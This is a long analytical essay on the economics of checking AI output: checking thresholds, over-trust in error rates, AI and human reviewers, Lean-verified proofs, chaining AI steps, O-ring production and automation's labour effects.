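Checking pays only while the chance of a remaining error is above q†. A careful checker with a bad draft works until that chance has fallen to the threshold and then stops. With a better draft, the checker starts closer to the threshold and reaches it sooner. The finished work has fewer errors only when the AI's own error rate drops below q†, where checking no longer pays.

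The time saved depends on the ratio between the old and new error rates. As long as the AI's error rate stays above the threshold, each tenfold fall saves about 11.5 minutes in this example. If errors are costly enough to put the threshold below 0.1%, going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy therefore saves as much checking time as going from 90% to 99%, although the improvement looks much smaller on a chart of test scores.

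Attaching sources to the AI's work makes errors easier to find. If this cuts the time to find an error from five minutes to two and a half, the threshold halves to 0.42%. With an error rate of 10%, the checker then needs only 7.9 minutes and lets through half as many errors. A buyer who cares about the quality of the finished work may therefore gain more from an AI whose work is easy to check than from a more accurate one.

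Whether the escape rate stays exactly constant depends on the assumed search curve. Lijo tried other curves, and the rate drifted as the AI improved. If the checker stops at the first error instead of reading for a fixed time, the rate rises slightly, from 0.60% when the AI errs in 30% of tasks to 0.84% when it errs in 2%. The rate also doesn't stay constant for documents short enough to check completely, since the checker may then catch every error. Nobody has yet tested with human checkers whether the number of escaped errors stays the same as models improve.

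### The evidence needed to stop checking

A firm may stop checking when q is below q†, but it has to find out what q is. If it audits k drafts and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/k). Getting that bound down to 0.85% takes 352 error-free audits. The number of audits needed is approximately three divided by the threshold.

Fifty drafts without an error show only that an AI's error rate is probably below 5.8%. That record might persuade many managers that the AI is reliable, but in the example, an error rate of 5.8% still makes more than nine minutes of checking per task worth paying for.

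The test is also hard for a good model to pass. An AI with a true error rate of 0.5% is accurate enough for unattended use, but it has only a 17% chance of getting through 352 audits without an error. If one error turns up, the firm needs roughly 560 audits in total to reach the same confidence. The audits also have to be thorough. An auditor needs 23 minutes per draft to find 99% of errors, so 352 audits take about 135 hours. A firm with a few hundred such tasks a year would need several years to recover that time, and by then it would probably be using a different model and have to establish the error rate again.

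When the stakes are lower, gathering enough evidence costs much less. If unattended use is acceptable at any error rate below 4.5%, about 67 clean audits are enough. For such work, the 140 faultless briefs by Claude Haiku 5.5 would have justified dropping the review.

### The cost of trusting an AI too much

Most firms will not audit hundreds of drafts, and their checkers will work from an impression of how reliable the AI is. Suppose a checker believes the error rate is m times lower than it is. As long as the checker still does some checking, the mistake has two effects:

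- The checker spends κ ln m fewer minutes on each draft.
- The rate of escaped errors rises from q† to mq†. Each extra escape costs c − R, and since q†(c − R) equals κ by definition, the extra escapes cost κ(m − 1) minutes.

The net loss is κ(m − 1 − ln m). If the AI errs in 10% of tasks and the checker thinks it errs in 1%, the checker spends 50 seconds on each draft instead of 12 minutes, and 85 errors escape per thousand tasks instead of 8.5. The net loss is then 33.5 minutes per task. A manager who timed the work would see a gain of about 12 minutes per task, because the errors take up time later, and often someone else's time.

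Small misjudgements matter little, since a checker who is wrong by a factor of two loses only a minute and a half. Large ones waste much less time when the checker is too cautious than when the checker is too trusting. A checker who thinks the AI is ten times worse than it is wastes seven minutes per task.

Lijo tested over-trust on an AI reviewer because an experimenter can control what it knows about the error rate. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, received the same kind of brief that Haiku had written, containing nine figures and sometimes one planted error. It could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, so checking the whole brief took nine lookups. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. A full check took 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of the briefs were wrong.

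When the reviewer knew the true error rate, it mostly followed this arithmetic. At a 2% error rate, it checked nothing in three quarters of its reviews, and at 10% or more it checked every line. It used either no lookups or all nine in 96% of the reviews, whereas the model had predicted a gradual increase in effort.

Lijo then gave the reviewer 40 drafts with a true error rate of 30% but told it the rate was 3%. It looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. When it had the true rate, no briefs went out with a wrong figure. Based on the time values in its instructions, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but added 135 minutes per draft in missed errors.

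The reviewer could recognise the errors, and it corrected them whenever it looked at a line that exposed one. A warning to treat the stated error rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of the 40 reviews with the warning, the reviewer noted that the figure was unverified and then checked nothing. This was a small test of one model with planted errors, and the reviewer did what its instructions implied, since 3% is below 4.5%. Still, it is worrying for a firm that uses AI reviewers that one wrong number in a prompt was enough to stop most of the checking.

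The consultants who used GPT-4 on a problem it handled badly were also faster and more often wrong than those who worked without AI. Those who had the model but no instruction in using it took 30.9 minutes on average, and 70.6% of them got the right answer. Those who also had some instruction took less time and were wrong more often.

Either over-trust or indifference would produce this pattern. A consultant has much less to lose from a wrong answer in an experiment than from a wrong answer to a client, so a participant who judged GPT-4's reliability perfectly might still have checked very little. The published results cannot distinguish between the two explanations. An experiment could do this by varying the penalty for a wrong answer or telling some participants how often the model fails.

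### Employees who check too little for good reasons

The ideal checker in Lijo's model weighs the full cost of a missed error, but employees have their own interests. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models an employee who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI and check the result, or give it to an AI without checking. The employee chooses the option with the best balance of success and effort. The employer cares more about success and less about the employee's effort.

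Under their default numbers, the AI succeeds in 65% of tasks and the employee in 75%. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the employee and 26 to the employer, who also bears 30% of the employee's effort. An employee may judge the AI correctly overall but be very poor at spotting its errors. If doing the task by hand takes effort worth 2 units, handing it over saves that effort but lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points, a loss of 1.4, so the employee comes out 0.6 ahead. The employer loses 2.6 from the lower chance of success, recovers only 0.6 in effort, and ends up 2.0 worse off.

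A better AI can make this worse. Suppose another employee checks just as badly but works faster, so doing the task by hand takes effort worth only 1 unit. With the original AI, this employee works by hand. If the AI's success rate rises to 70%, handing the task over costs the employee only 0.7, so the employee hands it over, and the employer is 1.0 worse off than before the AI improved. This cannot happen in Lijo's model, where the checker takes all the costs into account and a better AI always reduces the total.

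In Lijo's model, the ideal checker adjusts gradually as the AI improves, whereas in Huang and colleagues' model, the employee may switch abruptly from doing all the work by hand to doing none of it. An employer could therefore see no sign of trouble until a slightly better AI arrived. In the same model, employees who are good at checking gain the most from AI, and those who are bad at it can become less useful to their employer than they were without AI. Overestimating the AI widens the range of employees for whom this happens, while rewarding visible checking narrows it.

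Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with data on clinicians who read chest X-rays. Working alone, one clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 44.7% of cases, and the AI alone did so in 36.8%. With the AI's help, the clinician matched them in 39.5% and took about a third less time. Under the model, the clinician is estimated to have detected only 9% of the AI's errors. But there were only 38 cases, so the drop from working alone to working with the AI is a difference of two cases, which could easily be chance. An employer could estimate checking ability from its own records in the same way, but it would need many more cases.

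### Deciding which outputs to check

An AI's error rate can vary widely between outputs. Suppose the 5% error rate in the table is an average, with half the outputs wrong 0.2% of the time and the other half 9.8%. A checker who can't tell which half an output belongs to should spend 8.9 minutes on each, while one who can should skip the safer half and spend 12.2 minutes on each of the others, for an average of 6.1 minutes per output. Escaped errors also fall, from 8.5 to 5.2 per thousand outputs. Knowing where errors are likely therefore reduces both checking time and escaped errors, whereas lowering the average error rate doesn't reduce escaped errors until the rate is so low that checking is no longer worthwhile.

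Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, measured how much an AI's own statements of confidence help with this. The study covered six kinds of document work in financial services, such as extracting the terms of a fund or reconciling an account balance with a list of transactions. It ran four models on each, in three different setups, which gave 72 combinations. Every combination faced two standards. To pass the demonstration, the AI had to get everything right once on one case. The production standard required all of the following:

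- at least 99% accuracy over all cases and three repeated runs
- the same output each time for the same input
- real sources, with at least 95% of the quoted passages appearing in the document
- stated confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones reasonably well

Of the 72 combinations, 57 passed the demonstration and 32 met the production standard. Accuracy was still the most common problem, contributing to 22 of the 25 production failures among combinations that had passed the demonstration. The other three were accurate enough but failed for other reasons.

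The reconciliation task shows how a demonstration can mislead. One model with downloadable weights scored 92.7% across all the work but only 31.9% on reconciliation. It did about as well as random guessing when asked whether an account balanced, and it found the amount of the discrepancy much less often. A demonstration limited to the yes-or-no question would make this model look competent about half the time.

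The study then measured what share of the output a person would have to review to keep the remaining errors below 1%. The share was 100% when the AI simply did the task, and fell to 49% when the AI also had to cite its sources, state its confidence and decline if the document didn't contain the answer.

The first figure follows from Ahuja's method, which assigns a full review when there are no confidence ratings to justify skipping anything, even for tasks that every model did perfectly, such as extracting fund terms. The second figure is more informative and surprisingly good given how weak the confidence ratings were. On average they fell short of the study's production standard, and for summaries of real company filings they were hardly better than chance. In 3 of 20 cases, reviewing only the less confident outputs left more than 1% of errors. The standards also came from one practitioner,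 and most of the documents were artificial and tidier than real ones. A firm should expect to review more than half of its output at first, and to learn from its own errors what it can safely skip.

### AI as the checker

All of these costs come from human time, so a second AI that checks each draft for a few cents might reduce them. If it finds 80% of the errors in the earlier example, the error rate falls from 10% to 2%, and the best human checking time falls from 12.3 minutes to 4.3. A person still needs to check the draft, and more AI checking will not help if the second AI cannot recognise the remaining 20% of the errors. Those errors may also be harder for a person to find.

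Asking a model to review its own work has produced weaker results than this. Ahuja's third setup added a second pass in which the AI compared its output with the source and corrected it. The process took 2.3 times as long as simply doing the task and did not improve accuracy. The share of output that needed human review fell only from 49% to 44%, and the remaining errors exceeded 1% in 4 of 20 cases instead of 3. Accuracy on reconciliation was slightly lower after the second pass.

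Other research suggests that the type of task matters. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) found that models did improve their answers by revising them, most consistently when the answers were easy to verify. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), which studies how models explain their own mistakes, describes a finding that weaker models correct their own errors at a higher rate than stronger ones, because the errors that stronger models still make are deeper. If this holds generally, self-review will become less useful as models improve.

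This limit can vary, though. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training specifically in verification made even small models much better at judging their own solutions, and that the skill carried over to other models' solutions. The AI reviewer in Lijo's experiment also caught every planted error when it checked every line, but these errors were easy to catch because each was a wrong number that the company's accounts directly contradicted. An AI that has misapplied a rule may reread the source and make the same mistake, which is probably why the second pass helped so little on Ahuja's harder tasks.

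### Computer-checked proofs

Mathematics offers a much stronger form of machine checking. Lean is a programming language in which a mathematician, or an AI, can write a proof as code. A small program called the kernel then tests whether every step follows from the ones before, whereas a reviewer estimates whether the proof looks right. De Moura (2026) adds in *Lean* that other programs can check the same proofs independently.

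An exact checker changes the economics because it takes almost no human time and catches every invalid step. The AI's error rate then affects how many attempts it needs, but not the quality of what passes. An AI that fails nine times out of ten needs ten attempts on average, and the proof that passes is as sound as one from an AI that never fails.

AI has also made this kind of checking much easier. Translating a proof into Lean used to take experts a great deal of work, but *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow to verify their own papers.

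In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased model and withdrew three of them a day later. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 45% of the 722 papers came with Lean code, but the three withdrawn papers did not, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). This fits the case for such exact checking but is weak evidence for it, because all three failures came from one mistake and more than half of the papers had no Lean code anyway.

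People still have to check that the code proves the right theorem. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, so a version stated for all natural numbers is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the false version as a well-formed statement, but will never accept a proof of it. Of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not said that the code stated it, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that it did.

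Reading the statement is usually far less work than reading the proof, but it can still take a lot of work. The company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The file containing the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that a person would need to check. Ahuja's study had a similar problem on a small scale, because one of its answer keys was wrong. Two models lost marks for correct answers, while a third looked perfect because it had made the same mistake as the key. All the automatic checks passed, and Ahuja found the fault only by noticing an implausible result.

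Exact checking also works for some software. De Moura reported that in early 2026 an AI converted zlib, a widely used data compression library, into Lean and proved the code correct for every possible input. Compression suits this method because success is easy to define. Decompressing a compressed file must give back the original. Nobody can write an equally precise test for a good translation or sound legal advice, so firms still depend on a checker who exercises judgement for such work.

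### How much human checkers add

Another reply is that, although people must do this checking, they may not do it well enough to be worth their pay. If so, removing them does little harm.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason for doubt. A doctor and an AI who look at the same X-ray share much of their evidence, so the doctor learns less from the AI's agreement than from an independent second opinion. People tend to count the shared evidence twice. In the paper's model, someone who combines the evidence perfectly always adds something to the AI, but someone who double-counts can do worse with the AI than without it, and can also do worse than the AI alone.

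For example, suppose that the AI's information is 1.3 times as precise as the person's, that the person already knows two thirds of it, and that the person's own information is as precise as what everyone knew beforehand. Using the model's formulas, the average squared errors are:

| Who decides | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.500 |
| Person with AI, counting shared evidence twice | 0.462 |
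| AI alone | 0.435 |
| Person with AI, combining the evidence perfectly | 0.427 |

A person using the AI makes better decisions than they would alone, but worse ones than the AI would make alone. Even perfect judgement would improve on the AI by less than 2%, which would rarely cover the cost of the person's time. The model predicts that if people keep using the AI in the same way as it improves, the AI alone will eventually do best.

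In the same model, a human checker is more valuable when their evidence is independent of the AI's. Take a disease that affects one person in a thousand, and suppose that the doctor and the AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A positive result from only one of them means a 6.5% chance of disease. If both flag the patient using independent evidence, the chance is 83%. A checker who examines the patient therefore adds far more than one who looks again at the same image. Amin and colleagues recommend training AI systems to predict what people miss, which would also reduce the overlap between human and AI errors.

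The practical doubts are much older. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about operators who monitored automatic systems in factories and aircraft. Experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour. Operators also stop monitoring properly when a system has worked well for a long time. Making them keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An employer who rewards visible checking may therefore be rewarding people who are not paying attention.

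A firm installs an automatic system because it makes better decisions than the operator, and then asks the operator to judge whether those decisions are right. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Skills also fade without practice, so the most successful systems may need the most spending on operator training.

Reviewing documents is easier than watching a control panel in some ways. A reviewer can take breaks, reread a passage and look up a source, so the half-hour limit does not apply directly, but a long run of success probably still reduces attention. Under the checking model, a reviewer should spend 50 seconds per draft when the AI errs in 1% of tasks, and would then find one error in about 650 drafts. It is hard to imagine anyone staying alert while finding so few errors. The model keeps κ constant, but for real people it probably rises as errors become rarer.

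Bainbridge's remedies included alarms, regular practice at doing the work by hand, and machines designed to "fail obviously". Language models tend to fail in ways that are hard to notice, because their wrong answers are fluent. Stated confidence and cited sources are meant to make these failures more obvious, which is a good reason to demand them even when the confidence ratings are imperfect.

Poor human checking weakens the case for supervised use, but it does not make unattended use safer. If a reviewer needs an average of 20 minutes to find an error instead of five, the error rate above which checking is worthwhile rises from 0.85% to 3.4% in the earlier example. With an AI that errs in 10% of tasks, the reviewer should then spend 22 minutes on each draft and will still miss four times as many errors as in the five-minute case. If finding an error takes an hour, the threshold passes 10%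 and checking is no longer worthwhile. The firm would save the reviewer's wages, but escaped errors would cause an expected 60 minutes of damage per task. A firm that bore all of this damage would return to manual work wherever a reliable person could finish the task in much less than an hour, unless it could use one check to cover several AI steps.

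## Why firms give AI steps that it does badly

Most jobs consist of several steps, and a firm can save checking time by having an AI do several in a row and a person check only the last. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a firm with this option and finds that its cheapest arrangement may give the AI a step that a person does more cheaply, even one at which the AI usually fails.

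The firm has to complete a fixed sequence of steps, and it can handle each step in one of three ways:

- **Manual:** a person does the step without AI.
- **Augmented:** the AI does the step and a person checks the result, asking for new attempts until one is right.
- **Automated:** the AI does the step and passes the output straight to its own next step, and nobody looks at it.

The paper's example is a data scientist who defines a business question, finds the data, analyses them, drafts a report and presents it. If the data scientist has an AI find the data, analyse them and draft the report, those three steps form an AI chain. The data scientist reads the draft, but nobody separately inspects the data or the analysis.

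Below, p = 1 − q is the probability that the AI gets a step right. If requesting and checking one attempt at an augmented step takes t minutes, the step takes t/p minutes on average, because the AI needs an average of 1/p attempts. A chain succeeds only if the AI gets every step right, so its expected time is the last step's t divided by the product of all the steps' success probabilities. The earlier steps add no checking time, but they make each attempt more likely to fail.

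### The three-step example

The paper's main example has the following numbers, with its units of time read as minutes.

| Step | Time by hand | Time to check one AI attempt | AI's success rate | Expected time if augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Middle | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Last | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

A firm that considers each step separately gives the first two to a person and the last to the AI. This takes 25 + 6 + 4.4, or 35.4 minutes. If the AI does all three, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9, or about 26%, so the AI needs 3.9 attempts on average. Each attempt takes four minutes to check, for a total of 15.6 minutes.

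The firm loses time on the middle step, because adding it to the AI's last step takes 10.4 minutes in extra attempts, while a person could do it in 6. But giving the AI the middle step lets it do the first step in the same chain, with only the final result to check, which is quick. The AI does the first step reliably, so including it adds only 0.8 minutes instead of 25. The first step could not join the chain if a person did the middle step, because somebody would have to check the first step's output before continuing.

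With these numbers, the firm would still give the AI the middle step even if the AI were much worse at it. If the AI's success rate there fell below about 22%, the firm would do better to check the middle step's output before starting the last step. It would give the middle step to a person only if the rate fell below about 12%. Demirer and colleagues prove more generally that, however large a person's advantage at a step, there are neighbouring steps that would make the AI the cheaper choice.

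### Final checks and retries

Checking the first step on its own takes 25 minutes, as long as doing it by hand. But the example assumes that a four-minute check of the last step will reveal any mistake in the first. That can be true of a program with thorough tests, but is much less likely for a report based on the wrong data.

The chain saves time over the separate arrangement only if the final check takes less than about nine minutes per attempt. If the worker had to check all three steps each time, the chain would take more than two hours. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains may take longer to check, but reply that chaining still saves time if the extra checking takes less time than handling the added step on its own. In this example, that allows about five extra minutes of checking per attempt.

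The model also assumes that the AI costs nothing to run and that every attempt at a case has the same chance of success. But a 30% success rate could instead mean that the AI always gets three cases in ten right and always fails the other seven, which makes retrying useless. Then a firm that tries the chain once and returns to the separate arrangement after a failure needs 30.4 minutes on average, so it saves 5 minutes instead of 20. Most real tasks probably fall between these two possibilities.

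The cases the AI fails on may also be unusually hard for people. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), a paper on automating governance reviews, notes that a success rate on routine cases does not show whether the remaining cases take more work than average. Some steps also cannot be repeated, because an agent that pays the wrong supplier or deletes a shared file has done the damage before anyone checks its work.

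In the longer run, firms can redesign jobs around chains. Demirer and colleagues assume that a worker's wage reflects all the skills the job needs, and that a chain needs only the skill to check its last step. Suppose one worker handles all three steps and each requires one unit of skill. When the firm forms the chain, the wage bill, which is skill multiplied by time, falls from about 106 to 16. That is a saving of 85%, compared with 56% from time alone. But a worker hired only to judge the last step may be unable to recognise a mistake in the first, so the final check is least likely to work in the jobs where the firm saves most on wages.

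### The order of the steps

One check can cover several AI steps only if they are consecutive, so the order of the steps can change how much time they take. For example, a job might have two easy steps that take 8 minutes by hand and 6 to check, with an AI success rate of 70%, and two hard steps that take 6 minutes by hand and 3.5 to check, with a success rate of 30%. Neither kind is worth giving to the AI on its own.

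If easy and hard steps alternate, chaining does not help either, and a person does every step, which takes 28 minutes. If the two easy steps come first, one check can cover both, which cuts their time from 16 minutes to 12.2 and the time for the whole job to 24.2.

Studies of AI and employment often measure a job's exposure, the share of its tasks that AI could speed up. In this example both jobs have the same exposure, but one uses AI for half its steps and the other for none. Demirer and colleagues therefore propose a fragmentation index, which is higher when the steps that suit AI are more scattered. When every step takes equally long to check, and at least that long to do by hand, the order of the steps affects the index only through pairs of neighbouring steps. Multiplying the AI's success rates for the two steps in each pair and adding up the results gives a sum that is higher when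 the job is less fragmented.

### Sudden reorganisation

A small improvement in AI can also change the cheapest arrangement abruptly. The paper's example uses the middle and last steps from before and measures AI quality, q, from 0 to 1. The AI's success rate is q on the easy step and q¹¹ on the hard one.

| AI quality | Success on the hard step | Cheapest arrangement | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|
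| 0.40 | almost 0% | Person does both steps | 14.0 min |
| 0.70 | 2% | AI does the easy step | 11.7 min |
| 0.90 | 31% | AI does the easy step | 10.4 min |
| 0.95 | 57% | AI does both, with one check | 7.4 min |
| 0.99 | 90% | AI does both, with one check | 4.5 min |

Raising the AI's quality from 0.70 to 0.90 saves 1.3 minutes, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 saves 3 minutes. The firm starts using AI at a quality of 0.50 and forms the chain at about 0.92. At that second point, the value of a small improvement rises nearly thirtyfold, because it now raises the success rate of both steps.

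When the firm makes the switch, the AI still fails the hard step in more than half of its attempts. In the model, a firm that waited for the AI to become good at that step would wait too long. The gains from earlier improvements also don't reliably predict the gain from the next one. Demirer and colleagues connect this with the "productivity J-curve", the pattern in which technologies such as electricity brought modest gains until firms reorganised production around them.

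### Do real jobs contain AI chains?

To test the model, Demirer and colleagues needed to know which steps AI can do, which ones people use it for, and in what order the steps come. They combined several sources:

- O*NET, a US government database, divides more than 850 occupations into about 18,000 tasks. Human raters had already judged which of these a language model could help people do in half the time or less.
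- The Anthropic Economic Index matches millions of conversations with the chatbot Claude to O*NET tasks, and so shows where people use AI.
- O*NET does not give the order of tasks, so the researchers asked a language model, GPT-5-mini, to arrange each occupation's tasks in the most reasonable sequence.
- The Process Classification Framework (PCF), a catalogue of business processes such as procurement, lists steps in the order in which practitioners perform them. The researchers used 13,482 steps in 525 groups.

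| Prediction | Result in O*NET | Result in PCF |
|---|---|---|
| AI steps come in runs | Average run of 1.45 steps, longer than in random orders | Average run of 1.16 steps, against 1.09 in random orders |
| A step is more likely to go to AI if its neighbour does | 11 percentage points more likely, or 4 to 6 after comparing similar occupations or activities | Too few comparable steps to test |
| Scattered steps lead to less use of AI | No clear effect | Less use of AI |

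The third result has changed since the paper first appeared. In February 2026, Demirer and colleagues reported that scattering lowered AI use at the level of whole jobs. In the October version, they find no clear effect across O*NET occupations and rely on the PCF, where people recorded the order of steps.

These results are good evidence that AI use clusters, but they don't show whether anyone checked the work between steps. Two neighbouring tasks count as a run if people use Claude for both, even if they are different people at different firms who read every answer carefully. The average run is 1.45 steps long, so more than half of the runs contain a single step, which in the model is ordinary supervised use.

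The clustering could also arise simply because neighbouring steps often involve the same material, so an AI that suits one is likely to suit the next. Comparing similar activities across occupations cuts the neighbour effect by more than half but doesn't remove it. Demirer and colleagues describe their findings as associations and do not claim causation.

A further weakness is that GPT-5-mini supplied the order of the tasks. When the researchers tested the model on 345 business processes with a known order, it put 70% of adjacent pairs the right way round, compared with 50% by chance. In records of a university's travel claims, it placed "Request Payment" first, though it was the second-to-last step. A language model might also put tasks on similar topics side by side, creating runs that do not exist in real work. Ten differently worded prompts gave similar results, but that would not expose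 a bias that all the prompts share.

The PCF avoids this problem but has poor information on AI use. The researchers had to match its steps to O*NET tasks by the similarity of their descriptions, and only 15% matched closely enough. They counted the rest as steps that AI could not do and did not do. The estimated effect of scattering was negative at every matching threshold they tried, but its size ranged from 0.11 to 0.63 standard deviations.

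### O-ring production

An older theory seems to imply that firms should not give AI steps that it does badly. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) is named after the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In Kremer's model, a product keeps its full value only if workers do every task properly. A worker's skill is the expected share of the product's value that remains after their task, and the model multiplies these shares together. Kremer also assumes that quantity cannot replace quality, so two mediocre chefs are no substitute for a good one.

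Under this theory, the best firms lose the most from a weak step. Suppose a product takes ten steps, and nine of them each succeed 99% of the time. If the tenth step's success rate drops from 99% to 70%, the firm loses 26% of the product's full value. If the other nine steps each succeed only 80% of the time, the same drop loses it about 4%. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes the economist David Autor, who similarly concluded that when machines make some steps more reliable, the remaining human steps become more valuable.

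In an AI chain, by contrast, a firm accepts a step that AI does badly because the neighbouring steps are reliable. Both models multiply success probabilities, but they differ in the consequences of failure. A mistake in Kremer's model destroys value that the firm cannot recover, whereas a mistake in the three-step chain leads to another four-minute check.

Kremer also considers production in stages, where workers can spot a mistake before anyone wastes more work. Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands if their work was acceptable. The most skilled workers belong at the end, because a mistake there ruins more valuable work. This supports using AI for early steps and people for late ones. But there is less reason to inspect an AI's work between stages, since letting the AI continue from a bad start wastes almost nothing.

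If nobody checks the work, errors build up quickly. If each step has an independent probability p of being right, the chance that all n steps are right is pⁿ.

| Unchecked steps | 99% success per step | 95% success per step | 90% success per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 5 | 95% | 77% | 59% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 35% |
| 20 | 82% | 36% | 12% |
| 50 | 61% | 8% | 0.5% |

Dividing a job into smaller steps can counter this decline by making each step more reliable. *The O‐ring theory of the firm* says that a process has the O-ring property if the chance of a defect still rises towards certainty as the number of stages grows. If halving the size of each step also halves its error rate, the overall chance of success hardly changes, but if each step keeps some minimum error rate, a long enough sequence will almost always fail.

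A firm can tolerate frequent failures in a chain of AI steps if its final check is perfect. If each step fails with probability q, the average checking time per step is lowest when the chain has about 1/q steps. At a 95% success rate per step, that is about 20 steps, and nearly two in three attempts at the chain fail. If each check takes four minutes, then including repeat attempts, checking only the final result takes about 11 minutes on average, while checking all 20 steps separately takes about 84.

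If checks are imperfect, the O-ring problem returns. Suppose that each check in the three-step example catches 90% of failures, and that the two checks in the last row of the table miss errors independently. Suppose also that the AI starts again when the work fails the final check, and that the person's own work is always right.

| Arrangement | Time per task | Finished work that is wrong |
|---|---|---|
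| Person does the first two steps, AI does the last with a check | 35.4 min | 1.1% |
| AI does all three, with one check at the end | 12.1 min | 22.5% |
| AI does all three, with checks after the middle and last steps | 18.5 min | 3.8% |

The single check lets through so much bad work because the AI produces about three failed attempts for every good one, and each failure has a one-in-ten chance of passing the check. The chain also looks faster, at 12.1 minutes instead of 15.6, because the worker accepts some failures rather than asking for another attempt.

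A second check after the weak step adds about six minutes and removes most of the errors, so it saves time overall if an escaped error wastes more than about 34 minutes. Giving the first two steps back to a person saves time only if an escaped error wastes more than about ten and a half hours. In practice, the second check would help less than this, because an error that looked right the first time will often look right the second time too.

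Giving AI a sequence of steps that includes one it does badly makes most sense where failures are obvious at the end and another attempt costs little, as with well-tested code. Where errors are hard to see in the finished product, or do harm before anyone checks, the firm should have a person do the weak step, or at least check the AI's output right after it.

### Using the time that AI frees

O-ring production can give a firm a reason to use a machine that is worse than its worker. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) study a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks whose qualities multiply together. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on the rest. They call this the "focus" mechanism. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a lawyer who no longer has to review documents and can take more care over strategy.

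*How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, a blog post that explains the model, notes that output can rise even if the machine is slightly worse than the worker was. Under the model's formula, the machine can be much worse. Suppose a worker has ten tasks and the quality of each is proportional to the time spent on it. If a machine takes one task, the other nine each get 11% more time and become 11% better. The model multiplies the task qualities together, so these nine gains alone would raise output by a factor of about 2.6. Output therefore still rises as long as the machine's quality is at least 39% of the worker's.

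This depends on quality rising in proportion to time, which cannot continue once the work is nearly free of mistakes. If the worker gets each of ten tasks right 95% of the time, the whole job succeeds 60% of the time. Even if giving the tenth task to a machine freed enough time for the worker to do the other nine perfectly, the machine would have to succeed at least 60% of the time to match that. For a worker who gets each task right 99% of the time, the machine would need about 90%.

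Gans and Goldfarb also find that automating one task changes the return to automating others, so firms may adopt tools in bundles even when the technology improves smoothly. But the benefit of letting the worker focus on the remaining tasks disappears if the firm stops paying for the freed time. If the worker who gets each task right 95% of the time spends no longer on the other nine, and the machine gets the tenth right 80% of the time, the whole job succeeds 50% of the time instead of 60%.

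## Why firms save labour even when output barely improves

When AI frees part of a worker's time, a firm can put that time into better work or stop paying for it. Paying for fewer hours can be profitable even if output barely rises. A model by economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo explains why, and it implies that a mediocre machine may harm workers more than an excellent one.

### The task-based model

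Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, describe production as a set of tasks, some done by people and others by machines. A firm gives each task to whichever costs less. A worker's cost per task is the hourly wage divided by the number of tasks completed per hour, and a machine's is calculated the same way from its rental price. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, order the tasks from those best suited to machines to those best suited to people. Firms automate tasks in that order until they reach one that costs the same either way.

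The last task before that point saves the firm almost nothing, but the worker who did it loses the work just as completely as if the machine had been ten times cheaper. Economists call this loss of work the displacement effect. A productivity effect pulls the other way, because cheaper production lets customers buy more, and firms then hire people for the tasks that machines don't do. The size of the productivity gain is roughly

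productivity gain ≈ share of total costs spent on the automated tasks × proportional saving on those tasks

The displacement effect depends only on how much work the machines take over, so it can be large even when the saving is tiny. Suppose a firm spends $100 million a year, $60 million of it on wages, and AI takes over tasks that cost $5 million in wages.

| | AI is 2% cheaper | AI is 40% cheaper |
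|---|---|---|
| Wages for these tasks before | $5.0 million | $5.0 million |
| Cost of AI for the same tasks | $4.9 million | $3.0 million |
| Fall in the firm's total costs | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| Fall in the wage bill at the same output | 8.3% | 8.3% |

The firm would have to sell about 9% more to bring the wage bill back to $60 million at the same wages. If it passes its whole saving on to customers, a 2% price cut might raise sales that much where buyers are very sensitive to price, but a 0.1% cut will not do so in any market.

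Acemoglu and Restrepo call the 2% case "so-so automation", which displaces workers but raises productivity little. Errors can make a system that looks impressive only so-so. In the earlier worked example, if an escaped error costs $850, a task costs $35.00 with a person and $34.50 with unattended AI, so replacing the worker saves only 1.4%.

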